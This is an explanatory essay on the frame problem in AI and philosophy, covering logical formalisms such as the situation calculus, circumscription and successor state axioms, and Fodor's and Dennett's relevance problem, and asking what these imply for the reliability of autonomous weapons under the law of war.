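# The frame problem and the reliability of autonomous weapons

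## What the frame problem is, and which weapons it is said to affect

The frame problem is the problem, in artificial intelligence and philosophy, of how a reasoner keeps its picture of the world correct when something changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes a robot taking a tea-cup from a cupboard. The robot stores its information as a long list of sentences about the position of the cup, the room temperature, the date, the colour of the teapot and so on. When it takes out the cup, the sentence about the cup's position becomes out of date, while those about the temperature and the teapot are still true. But if a spoon was resting in the cup, the spoon has moved too, and the list now contains an error that the instruction "take the cup" would not have revealed.

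The example contains two separate problems. One is the logical frame problem, which is how to state in formal logic what an action leaves unchanged. A programmer can state that moving an object changes its position, but this does not imply that the object keeps its colour, because the statement does not rule out that moving an object also repaints it. The programmer needs a way to say that everything else stays the same without adding a separate sentence (a "frame axiom") for each unchanged thing. Logicians have found several ways to do this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia calls this form of the problem "more-or-less solved".

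The relevance problem concerns where to look. Even with a perfect notation, the robot has to find out that the spoon matters. It could go through its whole list after every action, which is fine for a list of fifty sentences and looks hopeless for a machine with anything near a person's stock of knowledge. It could check only the sentences that matter, but what matters depends on the job. If the robot is making tea, the important result of moving the cup is that someone can now fill it; if the robot is cleaning the cupboard, the important result is a bare patch of shelf. People sort this out all day without noticing. How they do it, and whether a machine could, is what philosophers usually mean by the frame problem. (The encyclopedia's own term is the "epistemological" frame problem.)

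The computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes set out the logical problem in 1969. The philosophers Daniel Dennett (1978) and Jerry Fodor (1983) widened it into the relevance problem. Fodor asked how a robot's program determines which beliefs to re-examine once the robot has begun to act.

The difficulty of the relevance problem depends on the setting. In a closed setting such as chess, the facts that could bear on a move are fixed before the game begins. In an open environment, such as a kitchen or a town with fighting in it, nobody can list beforehand the facts that may bear on a decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that classical AI, meaning programs that reason over stored sentences as the robot does, had its successes in closed settings. Philosophers posed the relevance problem for such programs, and they disagree about whether it also arises for neural networks,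 which learn from examples.

A similar problem could arise with a weapon, with an army truck in place of the cup and its passengers in place of the spoon. Suppose a drone correctly identifies the truck as a military vehicle and follows it for an hour, updating its position as it moves. During that hour the truck stops and picks up a family fleeing the fighting, but it looks the same from above. It may still be a lawful target, but an attacker now has to take the civilians into account, and nothing would prompt a system that tracks only the truck to check for them.

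Few writers on weapons mention the frame problem by name. Klincewicz (2015) does in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, the Frame Problem and Computer Security*, arguing that the software of such weapons must solve both the frame problem and the representation problem, which is how a machine comes to describe the world in categories such as "civilian". Most critics speak instead of judgment, context or common sense. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, a defence of autonomous weapons, says their core objection is that technical limits leave computers without the human-level judgment needed to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. This objection only partly overlaps with the relevance problem. A machine might also judge badly because its camera is poor or because its designers defined "combatant" wrongly, and neither failing has much to do with relevance.

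### Which weapons count as autonomous

The usual definition of an autonomous weapon depends on who selects the target. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive that governs these weapons in the United States, counts a weapon as autonomous if, "once activated, [it] can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version said "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted the removal of "human", but the change makes little difference because the directive defines an operator as a person.

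Under this wording, a weapon is autonomous even if someone is watching it and can call it off, as long as it can attack without that person's involvement. To count as only semi-autonomous, it must attack targets that an operator has chosen, either individually or as a particular group, such as one formation of tanks. If an operator sends a weapon to attack any tank of a certain model, the operator has specified only a type of target, and the weapon selects which tanks to attack.

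A very simple machine can meet this definition, and many old ones do. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* lists the close-in guns that most navies have used for decades to shoot down incoming missiles, anti-radiation missiles that home in on radio signals, certain anti-tank weapons, and many loitering munitions, which wait over an area for a target to appear. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, for example, searches for, tracks and fires on threats by itself. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, describes how American forces came to deploy weapons that automate every step of an engagement, from detection to attack. A drone that searches a street for people and decides which of them are fighters also meets the definition. Any argument about "autonomous weapons" in general has to cover both the Phalanx and the drone, and an argument from the relevance problem looks far stronger against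 the drone.

The Department of Defense treats the two differently. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Supervised systems that protect bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attack are exempt from that review if they target equipment and not people. The directive does not cover mines.

The American wording may soon change. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that. No new text appears to have come out by early December. Other governments have not settled on a definition either. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) considers the lack of an agreed definition a serious gap now that the Pentagon is pushing AI into weapons.

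It is hard to say how many weapons now in use choose human targets by themselves. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying Reuters, mentions concern about weapons with autonomous functions in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, but adds that their capabilities and the degree of human oversight vary. US officials approved a revised targeting doctrine in April 2026 without publishing it. According to the Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the doctrine acknowledges that American forces may have to adopt "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This assurance does not cover older missile defences, which select targets without AI, by such things as the speed and heading of an approaching object.

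### The rules an attack has to satisfy

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument, and left open whether it would be binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. In the meantime the general law of war applies. Its main rules on choosing targets are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, and four of them matter here.

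Article 48 sets out the principle of distinction, which obliges the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct operations only against military objectives. Article 51 forbids attacks on civilians as such and indiscriminate attacks, which include any attack with a weapon that its user cannot aim at a specific military objective. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* reads these provisions as rules mainly about how people use weapons. On that reading, an anti-tank weapon that sometimes mistakes heavy construction vehicles for tanks is lawful to use in some places but not in others.

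The rule of proportionality, in Articles 51(5) and 57, prohibits an attack on a military objective if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Commanders may launch attacks that they know will kill civilians, within that limit, but the rule sets no figure for it. Whoever applies the rule has to know who is near the target and what destroying the target is worth at that point in the campaign.

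Article 57, on precautions in attack, requires constant care to spare civilians. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian, and must choose weapons and methods that avoid or minimise civilian harm. They must therefore do more than recognise a target, because they also have to look for facts that would count against the attack.

*Hors de combat* means "out of the fight". Article 41 protects people in the enemy's power, people who clearly express an intention to surrender, and people whose wounds, sickness or unconsciousness leave them unable to defend themselves, as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. It also protects anyone whom the attacker should recognise as being in one of these states, so an honest failure to notice is not always an excuse. *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (Sparrow 2015) examines whether autonomous weapons could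 recognise surrender, and calls the problem profound and little studied. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* replies that the law requires only clear signs, such as raised hands and dropped weapons, and that machines can already detect these. It adds that the law judges attackers on the information reasonably available to them, so a pilot does not have to see what an infantryman on the ground would see.

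### What a reliability figure means

Much of the dispute is about whether these weapons are reliable enough, but both sides tend not to define reliability. It is the rate at which a system does what it is meant to do under stated conditions, and a rate given without those conditions is close to useless.

A hypothetical case shows how misleading a test result can be. Suppose an anti-tank weapon correctly recognises 99 per cent of tanks and mistakes 1 per cent of construction vehicles for tanks. On a test range with 100 tanks and 100 construction vehicles, it will attack 99 tanks and one construction vehicle, so 99 per cent of its attacks are correct. In a city that is rebuilding, with ten tanks and 1,000 construction vehicles, it will attack about ten of each. The weapon's error rates are the same, but about half of its attacks are now wrong. Even this example is optimistic, because it assumes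 that the city's construction vehicles look like those on the range. If they do not, the 1 per cent figure no longer holds either.

Defense One (2015) made a similar point with a weapon that performs perfectly 99.99 per cent of the time, which still means one failure in 10,000. The commentary lists encounters with uncertain and unpredictable environments among the causes of failure, and failures with that cause may all happen in the same town in the same week. Anews reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on "unpredictable" autonomous weapons, but predictability also depends on where a weapon is used. A weapon that is quite predictable over open water may be unpredictable in a market.

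American policy already ties a weapon's reliability to the conditions of its use. The Department of Defense requires that its AI have explicit, well-defined uses and that testing cover those uses. An approved weapon needs a new review if its intended environment or set of targets changes substantially. The department's directive lists "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" as a cause of failure, along with jamming, decoys and coding errors. It also accepts some risk, since reducing failure means bringing unintended attacks down to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission.

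The relevance problem affects reliability because stating the conditions under which a reliability figure holds requires knowing which conditions matter. The testers in the example above could have counted construction vehicles if they had thought of them. In an open environment there will be things they did not think of, and they cannot tell from a test result what those things are.

The resulting argument against autonomous weapons is narrower than the definition of the weapons themselves. It hardly touches a ship's gun firing at missiles far out at sea, where few facts can matter and the crew knows most of them. It also leaves room for a commander to settle the questions of relevance beforehand, by choosing where and when to release the weapon. With its scope marked in this way, the claim comes to this:

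1. To attack lawfully, an attacker has to judge which facts of the situation matter.
2. In an open environment nobody can fix in advance which facts those will be.
3. A machine cannot work them out for itself when it gets there.
4. An autonomous weapon in an open environment will therefore make unreliable decisions, and people will find it hard to answer for them.

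## Describing what an action leaves unchanged

The frame problem first came up in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy and Hayes, 1969), which describes a program that stores its knowledge as sentences in a formal language, looks for a course of action, and acts once it can prove from those sentences that the action will achieve its goal. Such a program needs a notation for change. The paper uses the situation calculus, versions of which logicians still use.

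### The situation calculus

A situation is the complete state of the universe at one instant. Nobody could write one down in full, so the program works with a few facts about each situation and derives others from them. A fluent is a property that can hold in one situation and fail in another, such as whether it is raining in a given place. Formally it is a function of situations: raining(x, s) is true exactly when it is raining at place x in situation s. Actions lead from one situation to the next. The expression do(a, s) stands for the situation that results when someone performs action a in situation s. (McCarthy and Hayes wrote "result" instead of "do" and also named the person acting.)

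A designer can use this notation to write effect axioms, which are laws about what actions bring about. In an example from the 1969 paper, if a person is at a safe and has a key that fits it, the safe is open in the situation that results from using the key.

McCarthy and Hayes ran into the problem in a slightly longer proof. A program should be able to prove that if one person looks up another's number in the telephone book and dials it, the two will end up in conversation. They wrote down seven premises, including that the caller has a telephone and that the other person is at home. The conclusion did not follow, because those two premises described only the situation before the caller opened the book. Nothing guaranteed that the caller would still have the telephone afterwards, or that the other person would still be at home. McCarthy and Hayes repaired the proof by adding that looking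 up a number does not change these facts, and admitted that this was ad hoc.

### Painting and moving

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a simpler example, with two effect axioms:

- After Paint(x, c), the colour of x is c.
- After Move(x, p), the position of x is p.

Object A starts out red and in the house. Someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. A program can use the painting axiom to prove that A is blue straight after the painting, and the moving axiom to prove that A is in the garden straight after the move. But it cannot prove that A is still blue in the garden, because a proof has to hold in every world that satisfies the axioms, and both axioms hold in a world where moving things to the garden turns them green.

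The obvious remedy is to add two frame axioms:

- If x has colour c, it still has colour c after Move(x, p).
- If x is at position p, it is still at p after Paint(x, c).

Now we can prove that A is blue in the garden, because A is blue after the painting and moving preserves colour. But most actions leave most fluents unchanged, so nearly every pairing of an action with a fluent needs its own frame axiom. McCarthy and Hayes put the number at mn for n actions and m fluents, which means up to about 100,000 axioms for 100 actions and 1,000 fluents. Soutchanski (2025), in *Introduction to Situation Calculus*, counts twice as many, because a true-or-false fluent needs one axiom for staying true and another for staying false.

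The designer has to think of every frame axiom, and the program has to reason efficiently with all of them. Both tasks are harder than storing the axioms. Adding one new action can require another 1,000 frame axioms, even if the action affects only two or three things.

### A default that classical logic cannot express

People rely on the law of inertia, the assumption that a property stays as it was unless something is known to have changed it. This is easy to state in English, but classical logic cannot express it because classical logic is monotonic, which means that whatever follows from a set of premises still follows when more premises are added.

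Suppose a designer writes an axiom that moving an object never changes its colour, and later remembers that someone might move an object into a pot of paint (the encyclopedia's example). The designer adds an axiom that a red object moved into blue paint turns blue. The original axiom still implies that the object stays red, so the program can now prove that the object is both red and blue, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. The designer has to write the exception into the original axiom, then do the same for each further exception, and nobody knows how many there will be.

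In everyday reasoning, people can drop a conclusion when they learn something new. *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* (Hanks and McDermott, 1986) gives the example of a student who usually meets an advisor on Thursdays. The student expects a meeting next Thursday because there is no reason to think that day will be unusual, but drops the expectation on hearing that the advisor will be out of town. Logics that let a new premise cancel an old conclusion in this way are called non-monotonic.

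McCarthy proposed circumscription as a solution to the frame problem. It uses a predicate AB, for "abnormal", where AB(f, e, s) means that something about event e in situation s stops fact f from being true. The designer then needs only one general axiom of persistence: if f holds in s and is not abnormal with respect to e, then f still holds after e. On its own, this axiom achieves nothing, because the program cannot prove that anything is normal. Circumscription makes such proofs possible by assuming no more abnormality than the axioms require.

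A model is any way the world could be that satisfies all the axioms. A model is minimal if no other model's abnormalities are a proper subset of its own. A conclusion follows by circumscription if it is true in every minimal model. Suppose someone moves a red object once, from the house to the garden. The object's position has to change, so every model contains that abnormality. Nothing requires its colour to change, so it stays red in every minimal model. If the designer later adds the axiom about the paint pot, the minimal models for a move into the pot will change, and it will no longer follow that the object stays red after such a move. The new axiom doesn't cause a contradiction.

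### The Yale shooting problem

McCarthy tried circumscription on a toy world of blocks that could be moved and painted, hoping that blocks would keep their colours and positions in all the minimal models. Lifschitz recounts in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* that in some models they did not. Hanks and McDermott, at Yale, showed the failure with a much smaller example, which they developed further in a 1987 journal article.

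A man is alive at the start. Someone loads a gun, waits for a while, and then shoots him. There are four axioms:

1. The man is alive in the initial situation.
2. After a load, the gun is loaded.
3. If the gun is loaded, a shot leaves the man dead, and the shot is abnormal with respect to his being alive.
4. Facts persist through events unless they are abnormal with respect to them.

No axiom connects waiting with any change, so the man should end up dead. Working forward in time gives this answer. After the first event, the man is alive and the gun is loaded. Nothing requires an abnormality during the wait, so the gun stays loaded. The shot then kills him, and his death is the only abnormality in the story.

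But it is also possible to work backward from the assumption that nothing about the shot was abnormal, so that the man survived it. By the third axiom, the gun cannot have been loaded at the time of the shot. It was loaded just after the load action, so it must have become unloaded during the wait. This is also an abnormality, but again the only one.

| | Expected model | Other minimal model |
|---|---|---|
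| After the load | man alive, gun loaded | man alive, gun loaded |
| After the wait | man alive, gun loaded | man alive, gun unloaded |
| After the shot | man dead | man alive |
| Only abnormality | the shot ends the man's life | the wait unloads the gun |

No model is free of abnormalities, so both of these models are minimal, and Hanks and McDermott found no other minimal models. Circumscription supports only conclusions that hold in both. The program can therefore prove that the man is alive until the shot, but not whether he survives it. Hanks and McDermott got the same result in two other non-monotonic logics.

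This happens because circumscription compares sets of abnormalities without regard to when they occur. The computer scientist Yoav Shoham suggested preferring the models in which abnormalities happen as late as possible. This selects the expected model, because the shot comes after the wait. Hanks and McDermott accepted that it handled the example, but objected that the answer then came from the preference about time, and the general logic added nothing essential. They also pointed out that the preference can be wrong, since if several years pass between the wait and the shot, it is no longer reasonable to assume that the gun is loaded. The law of inertia has no time limit, which is a weakness in any system that keeps relying on an old observation.

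### Reiter's successor state axiom

Some logicians gave up on default reasoning and instead had the designer write down everything that could explain a change in a given property, an approach called explanation closure. In Lifschitz's example, Alice is in a room, Bob is outside, and then Bob enters. If entering is the only action that affects who is in the room, the designer can add that anyone who was outside and is now inside must have entered, and that nobody who was inside is now outside. It then follows by classical logic that Alice is still in the room.

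The logician Raymond Reiter turned this into a general recipe. In *The frame problem in the situation calculus* (1991) he gave what he called "a simple solution (sometimes)". For each fluent F, the designer collects every way in which F can become true and every way in which it can become false, and combines them in a single successor state axiom:

F(do(a, s)) ≡ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s))

The left-hand side is the claim that F holds after action a, and ≡ means "exactly when". The right-hand side gives two ways this can happen, joined by ∨ ("or"). The first, γ⁺(a, s), covers all the cases in which doing a in situation s makes F true. The second, in brackets, covers persistence, where F was already true in s and (∧) doing a does not (¬) make F false. The cases in which a would make F false are covered by γ⁻(a, s). The designer also has to ensure that γ⁺ and γ⁻ are never true together, or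 the axioms would make F both true and false.

The axiom applies to every action a, so it replaces all the frame axioms for F. In the version for colour in Soutchanski's notes, an object has colour c after an action exactly when either the action was painting it c, or it already had colour c and the action was not painting it some other colour. Moving object A to the garden does not paint it, so it is still blue there.

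The axioms also give the correct result for the Yale example. Loading is the only action in the story that makes the gun loaded, and nothing in the story unloads it, so γ⁻ for "loaded" has no cases. The axioms no longer allow a world in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait, so it stays loaded and the shot kills the man.

For F fluents and A actions, Soutchanski counts F + A axioms, with one successor state axiom for each fluent and one axiom for each action stating when someone can perform it. With 1,000 fluents and 100 actions, that makes 1,100 axioms, compared with the 100,000 or 200,000 frame axioms needed before. The count excludes the axioms stating that actions with different names are different, which the program needs to prove that moving is not painting. The number of these axioms grows with the square of the number of actions, but writing them is routine.

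Each axiom stays short only if few actions affect its fluent, which is usually the case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, one of Fodor's objections to the law of inertia was that some actions change a great many things at once. The encyclopedia's example is detonating a bomb. In a description of a battlefield, an explosion would have to appear in γ⁻ for a large share of the fluents. The axioms would be longer, but they would still work.

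A short description can still be slow to reason with. In *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, Thielscher (1999) separates the representational frame problem, which successor state axioms solve, from the inferential frame problem of computing what is still true. To keep its description of the state current, a program would have to run through all 1,000 successor state axioms after every action, even if the action changed only one fluent. Thielscher's alternative uses axioms that update the state description as a whole.

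### An invented example: the truck's cargo

The following example is made up for illustration. A surveillance system is following a civilian truck that is of military interest only because it carries weapons. The designer has provided the fluent Carrying, for "the truck is carrying weapons", and believes that only loading and unloading weapons can affect it. The successor state axiom is:

Carrying(do(a, s)) ≡ a = load ∨ (Carrying(s) ∧ a ≠ unload)

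Here "a = load" is γ⁺ and "a = unload" is γ⁻. If the truck starts out carrying weapons and drives to a depot, it is still carrying them, because driving is neither loading nor unloading. When the crew unloads it, Carrying becomes false, and it stays false when the truck drives away because nobody has loaded it again. The designer needs no separate axioms for refuelling, changing drivers or crossing a bridge.

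Suppose that thieves empty the truck before it reaches the depot. Theft is not in γ⁻, so the system still concludes that the truck is carrying weapons. It does not mark this conclusion as doubtful, because the conclusion follows deductively from the axiom. The designer can add theft to γ⁻, then the transfer of the weapons to another vehicle, and so on for each case they think of.

A complete list would not help if the crew unloaded the truck under a roof, out of view of the system's sensors. The axiom gives the right result for any action the program has a record of, but it would have no record of this one. Brachman and Levesque (2005) include this among the limitations of the basic situation calculus, which covers only known actions and does not allow for hidden actions by outsiders. Better sensors might detect the unloading, but they would not supply a missing entry in γ⁻.

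### Indirect effects

Many changes are side effects of other changes. When the robot moves the tea-cup, the spoon in it moves too. The ramification problem is how to describe such indirect effects without listing each one under every action that might cause it.

McCarthy and Hayes already had a law that covers part of the tea-cup case: if x is in y and y is in z, then x is in z. But combining a law like this with the law of inertia can produce a contradiction. Suppose the truck is carrying missiles in a crate, and the designer has written a successor state axiom for the missiles' location that mentions only actions performed on the missiles themselves. The crew then lifts the crate onto the ground. Nobody has touched the missiles directly, so by that axiom they are still in the truck. But they are also still in the crate, which is now on the ground, so by the law about containers they are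 on the ground too.

The designer can prevent this by working out the indirect effects beforehand and writing them into the axioms, so that moving anything that contains the missiles also counts as moving the missiles. Reiter's method assumes that the designer has done this for every indirect effect. Soutchanski calls that a strong assumption, but a manageable one if the dependencies are not circular.

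Lifschitz describes the RCS Advisor, a program for checking whether the Space Shuttle could still manoeuvre in orbit after several parts of its control system had failed. In the program, flipping a switch directly changes only the switch's position, and all other effects follow from rules about how the system works. Explanation closure does not extend easily to descriptions that derive indirect effects in this way. The program's creators instead used a default rule that Reiter had published in 1980, under which a property that held before an action still holds afterwards if it is consistent to assume so. Many researchers doubted for years after the Yale example that default rules could solve the frame problem, but Hanks and McDermott had not tested this one.

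The program avoids the mistake about the gun if the designer also writes the effects of actions as one-way rules. It can then infer from a loaded gun and a shot that the target dies, but it cannot infer from the target's survival that the gun was unloaded.

The RCS Advisor is good evidence that the logic works in a serious application. It is also a favourable case, because people had designed the shuttle's control system and its engineers could say which parts were connected to which.

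### Unlisted preconditions

An action can also fail to have its usual effect. McCarthy and Hayes listed things that might prevent the telephone call in their example. The page with the number may be missing, someone may have inked the number out, the caller may be blind, the telephone system may be out of order, or the other person may suddenly fall ill. A designer can add a condition to rule out each of these, but can always think of more. This is the qualification problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* describes as the need to presume that an action will succeed once a short list of essential prerequisites has been met.

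McCarthy and Hayes suggested an operator called "normally". For example, dialling the number of someone who is at home normally leads to a conversation, so the program may conclude that it probably will, unless it has a statement to the contrary, such as that the telephone system has broken down. They warned that the idea was tentative and might prove useless. McCarthy later proposed circumscription for this purpose too, as a way to presume that there are no unmentioned obstacles.

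In Reiter's blunter approach, the designer gives each action a single axiom with the conditions under which it is possible, and treats those conditions as complete. In Soutchanski's example, a robot can move a block to the table exactly when nothing is on top of the block and the block is not already on the table. The method ignores qualifications described in the notes as "minor", such as the condition of the robot's arm.

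This policy is sensible for toy blocks. For the truck, a jammed door may seem minor, but suppose the system detects the crew opening the back and starting work, and classifies this as an unload. If the crates are stuck and the crew gives up, the system will conclude that a truck full of weapons is empty. Whether a qualification is minor depends on how someone will use the conclusion, and the designer has to decide which qualifications to leave out before knowing that.

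### The condition of a complete list

Murray Shanahan, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the frame problem, considers the logical problem more or less solved. He adds that even researchers who work strictly in logic no longer see it as a serious obstacle. A full solution also has to handle simultaneous actions, uncertain outcomes and continuous change. Reiter's basic method covers none of these, but researchers have extended their methods in these directions, and there seems to be little reason to dispute Shanahan's judgment. A critic of autonomous weapons who argued that a computer cannot represent what stays the same when a truck drives down a road would be raising a problem that was more or less solved about thirty years ago.

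But Reiter's solution works only if the effect axioms cover all the ways in which each fluent can change, which Soutchanski calls the causal completeness assumption. *Explanation Closure, Action Closure* illustrates Reiter's method with a wall that changes colour if and only if someone paints or wallpapers it, but real walls also fade in the sun and blacken in fires. Default methods have a similar weakness. They spare the designer from stating that nothing else affects a property, but a program that assumes persistence by default will be wrong about the wall's colour after a fire if its designer left fires out.

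The list of fluents has to be adequate as well: without a fluent for passengers, the truck system would never consider them.

Logicians working on these solutions knew about the condition. In *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem*, Schubert (1990) presented an efficient method for worlds with "fully specified actions". He suggested that its ultimate limitation might be the lack of any uniform way to decide which fluents an agent can affect in a given domain, and he thought probabilistic methods looked promising for this. For the shuttle's control system, engineers could list these fluents from their knowledge of the design. For a truck on a public road in wartime, the designer would have to know beforehand everything that might happen to the truck and affect the decision, and the logic provides no way to find that out. Whether systems that learn from data need such a list is a separate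 question.

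## Deciding what is relevant

Even if a designer managed to give a robot a complete list of everything that might change each fact, the robot would still have to pick, before each action, the few conclusions that matter to the job from the huge number it could draw. This is the relevance problem, and philosophers have mostly argued about it through imaginary cases.

### Three robots and a bomb

Dennett, in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), imagines a robot called R1 that has to look after itself. Its spare battery is on a wagon in a locked room with a time bomb. R1 finds the room and the key, forms a plan called PULLOUT(Wagon, Room, t), and pulls the wagon out before the bomb goes off. But the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 had this information in its memory but did not infer that pulling out the wagon would also bring out the bomb.

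The designers then build R1D1, the "robot-deducer", which works out the side effects of a plan before acting on it. Faced with the same room, it forms the same plan and starts deducing. It proves that pulling the wagon out will not change the colour of the walls. The bomb explodes while it is proving that the wheels will turn more times than the wagon has wheels.

The designers decide that their next robot must tell relevant implications from irrelevant ones, so they build R2D1, the "robot-relevant-deducer", to label each implication. They find it sitting outside the room, doing nothing. When they shout at it, it answers that it is busy ignoring thousands of irrelevant implications, and that it puts each one on a list of things to ignore as soon as it finds it. R2D1 is still outside the room when the bomb goes off.

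The three robots fail for different reasons. R1 did not consider side effects. It missed an indirect effect of a kind logicians can handle, and a law about things that rest on other things would have saved it. R1D1 could have reached the right conclusion eventually, but it deduced side effects in no useful order and ran out of time. R2D1 had a test for relevance, and nothing in the story suggests that the test gave wrong answers. But it had to derive every implication before testing it, so it saved no time over R1D1.

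Dennett quotes the AI researcher Marvin Minsky to explain why more axioms would not have helped R2D1. In classical logic, new axioms never cancel old conclusions, so an axiom about relevance leaves all the unwanted theorems in place and adds new theorems about their irrelevance. Dennett concludes that a robot needs a design that "genuinely ignores most of what it knows". It has to work with a well-chosen part of its knowledge, without inspecting the rest to choose it.

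The designers also could not have given the robot a short list of relevant facts with the bomb's position at the top. Gryz (2013) shows this in *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* by varying the story. If the battery is on the floor, the robot can pick it up and leave the wagon behind, so it no longer matters that the bomb is on the wagon. If the temperature outside the room is −100°C, cold enough to freeze the bomb, the robot can safely pull the wagon out, so the plan's safety depends on a temperature that nobody had reason to consider before.

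Dennett argues that the frame problem is different from the problem of induction, which is how to justify expectations about the future from past observations. Some philosophers think they are the same. He asks us to suppose that R1D1 has the correct probability for every effect of its plan. It has a probability of 0.7864 that the wheels will make an audible noise, 0.999996 that there will be no live elephants in the room, and 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon. R1D1 would still have to find the probability about the bomb in time.

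According to Gryz, a research consortium in Texas set out in 1984 to build CYC, a database of common sense, by entering about 100 million facts by hand, such as that water flows downhill and that you can't walk through a closed door. As many as thirty people worked on it at once, and after six years they had entered over a million facts. The project left the consortium soon afterwards. Gryz argues that a store of facts is useless without a mechanism for applying them. This is plausible, but CYC is weak evidence for it, because the database had only about 1 per cent of its intended facts and might have disappointed for that reason.

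### The "sleeping dog" strategy

R1D1 wasted time on things that moving the wagon would not affect. Most classical AI programs avoid this with a strategy that the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1987) called "sleeping dog". After an action, the program updates only its descriptions of things the action has changed and leaves the rest as they were. The robot with the tea-cup updates the position of the cup and the contents of the cupboard, but does no work on facts such as the date or the temperature, however many of them it has stored.

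This deals with R1D1's difficulty but brings back R1's. Dennett considers an early version from 1971, in which a program treats everything as unchanged except what the definition of the action explicitly mentions. In his example, he carries a turkey sandwich on a plate to the table. If the definition of carrying mentions only the plate, the program's description still has the turkey in the kitchen. A designer can patch the definition of "carry" or of "plate", but Dennett expects each patch to cause trouble somewhere else.

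The strategy saves work well once something has settled which facts an action affects. That leaves the question, raised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, of how the robot could ever determine that it had revised everything that needed revising. A program that ignores the spoon because its task did not involve one has no way to determine this.

### Fodor's argument

Fodor thought that the question had no computational answer. His argument runs roughly as follows:

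1. Anything a reasoner knows may turn out to bear on a given conclusion.
2. No boundary drawn in advance is therefore certain to contain everything that bears on it.
3. A computation has to finish, so it must confine itself to part of what the reasoner knows.
4. It will therefore miss things that matter.

Fodor models the first step on science, where the evidence for a theory may come from a field that nobody had connected with it. In everyday reasoning, too, a seemingly unrelated fact can turn out to be relevant. The date of a religious festival can affect whether the bakery has bread this morning, for example, if the baker observes the festival.

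Fodor calls a process "informationally unencapsulated" if it can draw on information from any source in this way. Some mental processes cannot. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of the same length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has just measured them. Vision does not use the measurement because it draws on only a small stock of information, which helps to make it fast. Fodor believed that psychologists could explain such processes as computations, but he saw a fundamental barrier to giving the same kind of explanation of how people form beliefs.

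Fodor also described the frame problem as "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking", seen from an engineer's point of view. A robot checking the consequences of its plan has to stop at some point, even though the next fact on its list might be the one that matters. R1 failed because it stopped checking too early, and R1D1 because it kept checking for too long.

The first two steps seem right for any reasoner in an open environment. The third is doubtful as it stands. The fourth does not specify how often a computation will miss something or how serious the omissions will be, so even a robot that overlooks one important fact in a million decisions would satisfy it.

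#### Cheap access to everything

Internet search engines are a counterexample to the third step, if it means that a fast process can't have access to most of the stored information. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a search for "banana" and "mandolin" takes a fraction of a second to find every page, out of several billion, that mentions both words. The engine has access to all of these pages but doesn't have to read them one by one, because it has an index.

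Such an index would have saved R1. Before moving the wagon, the robot could have looked up everything it had stored about the wagon, and the bomb would have been near the top of the results. Looking up whatever is linked to the objects in a plan is a good rule and takes little computation. But it would not have turned up the freezing weather in Gryz's variation, because nothing about the wagon is linked to the temperature outside.

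The person at the keyboard chooses the words "banana" and "mandolin", but according to the encyclopedia, a reasoner has to work out for itself that bananas and mandolins, of all things, matter to its task. Indexing shows that a machine can access everything it has stored with little computation, but it does not explain how the machine would recognise what to look up.

Carruthers (2003), in *On Fodor's Problem*, offers another way around the third step. He suggests that the mind consists of specialised modules, and that sentences of natural language might combine their outputs. A further component would generate new sentences for the mind to consider. If something like this is right, flexible thinking does not require a single process that consults everything.

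#### Good enough reasoning

Other critics of Fodor accept his fourth step but deny that it matters. The economist Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that human rationality is bounded: people have limited time and ability to calculate, so they settle for what is good enough. McDermott used the same idea against Fodor. People often fail to foresee a consequence even when they have all the information they need to derive it, as beginners at chess do.

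Dennett makes a similar observation about moving a piano. People think the job through beforehand, sometimes even walk through it, and still get stuck on an obstacle they could have foreseen. He suspects that people usually avoid painting themselves into corners more by remembering stories about fools who did so and checking their progress as they go than by planning well.

Steven Pinker adds, in *So How Does the Mind Work*, that Fodor sets the standard too high by measuring common sense against what the scientific community has achieved over millennia. Individual people do nothing so impressive when they decide what to believe, so the gap between them and computational models may be an illusion.

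Fodor replied that a limit on thinking has to fall somewhere, and that appealing to human limits does not settle where. A heuristic, or rule of thumb, may limit a robot to considering a hundred facts, but somebody still has to explain which hundred it should consider.

Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, argues that using rules of thumb to decide what is relevant leads to a dilemma. If the right moment to use a rule depends on the context, the robot has to recognise the context before it can use the rule, and the problem returns. If the rule applies everywhere, it cuts down the search, but there is no reason to expect the facts it leaves out to be the irrelevant ones.

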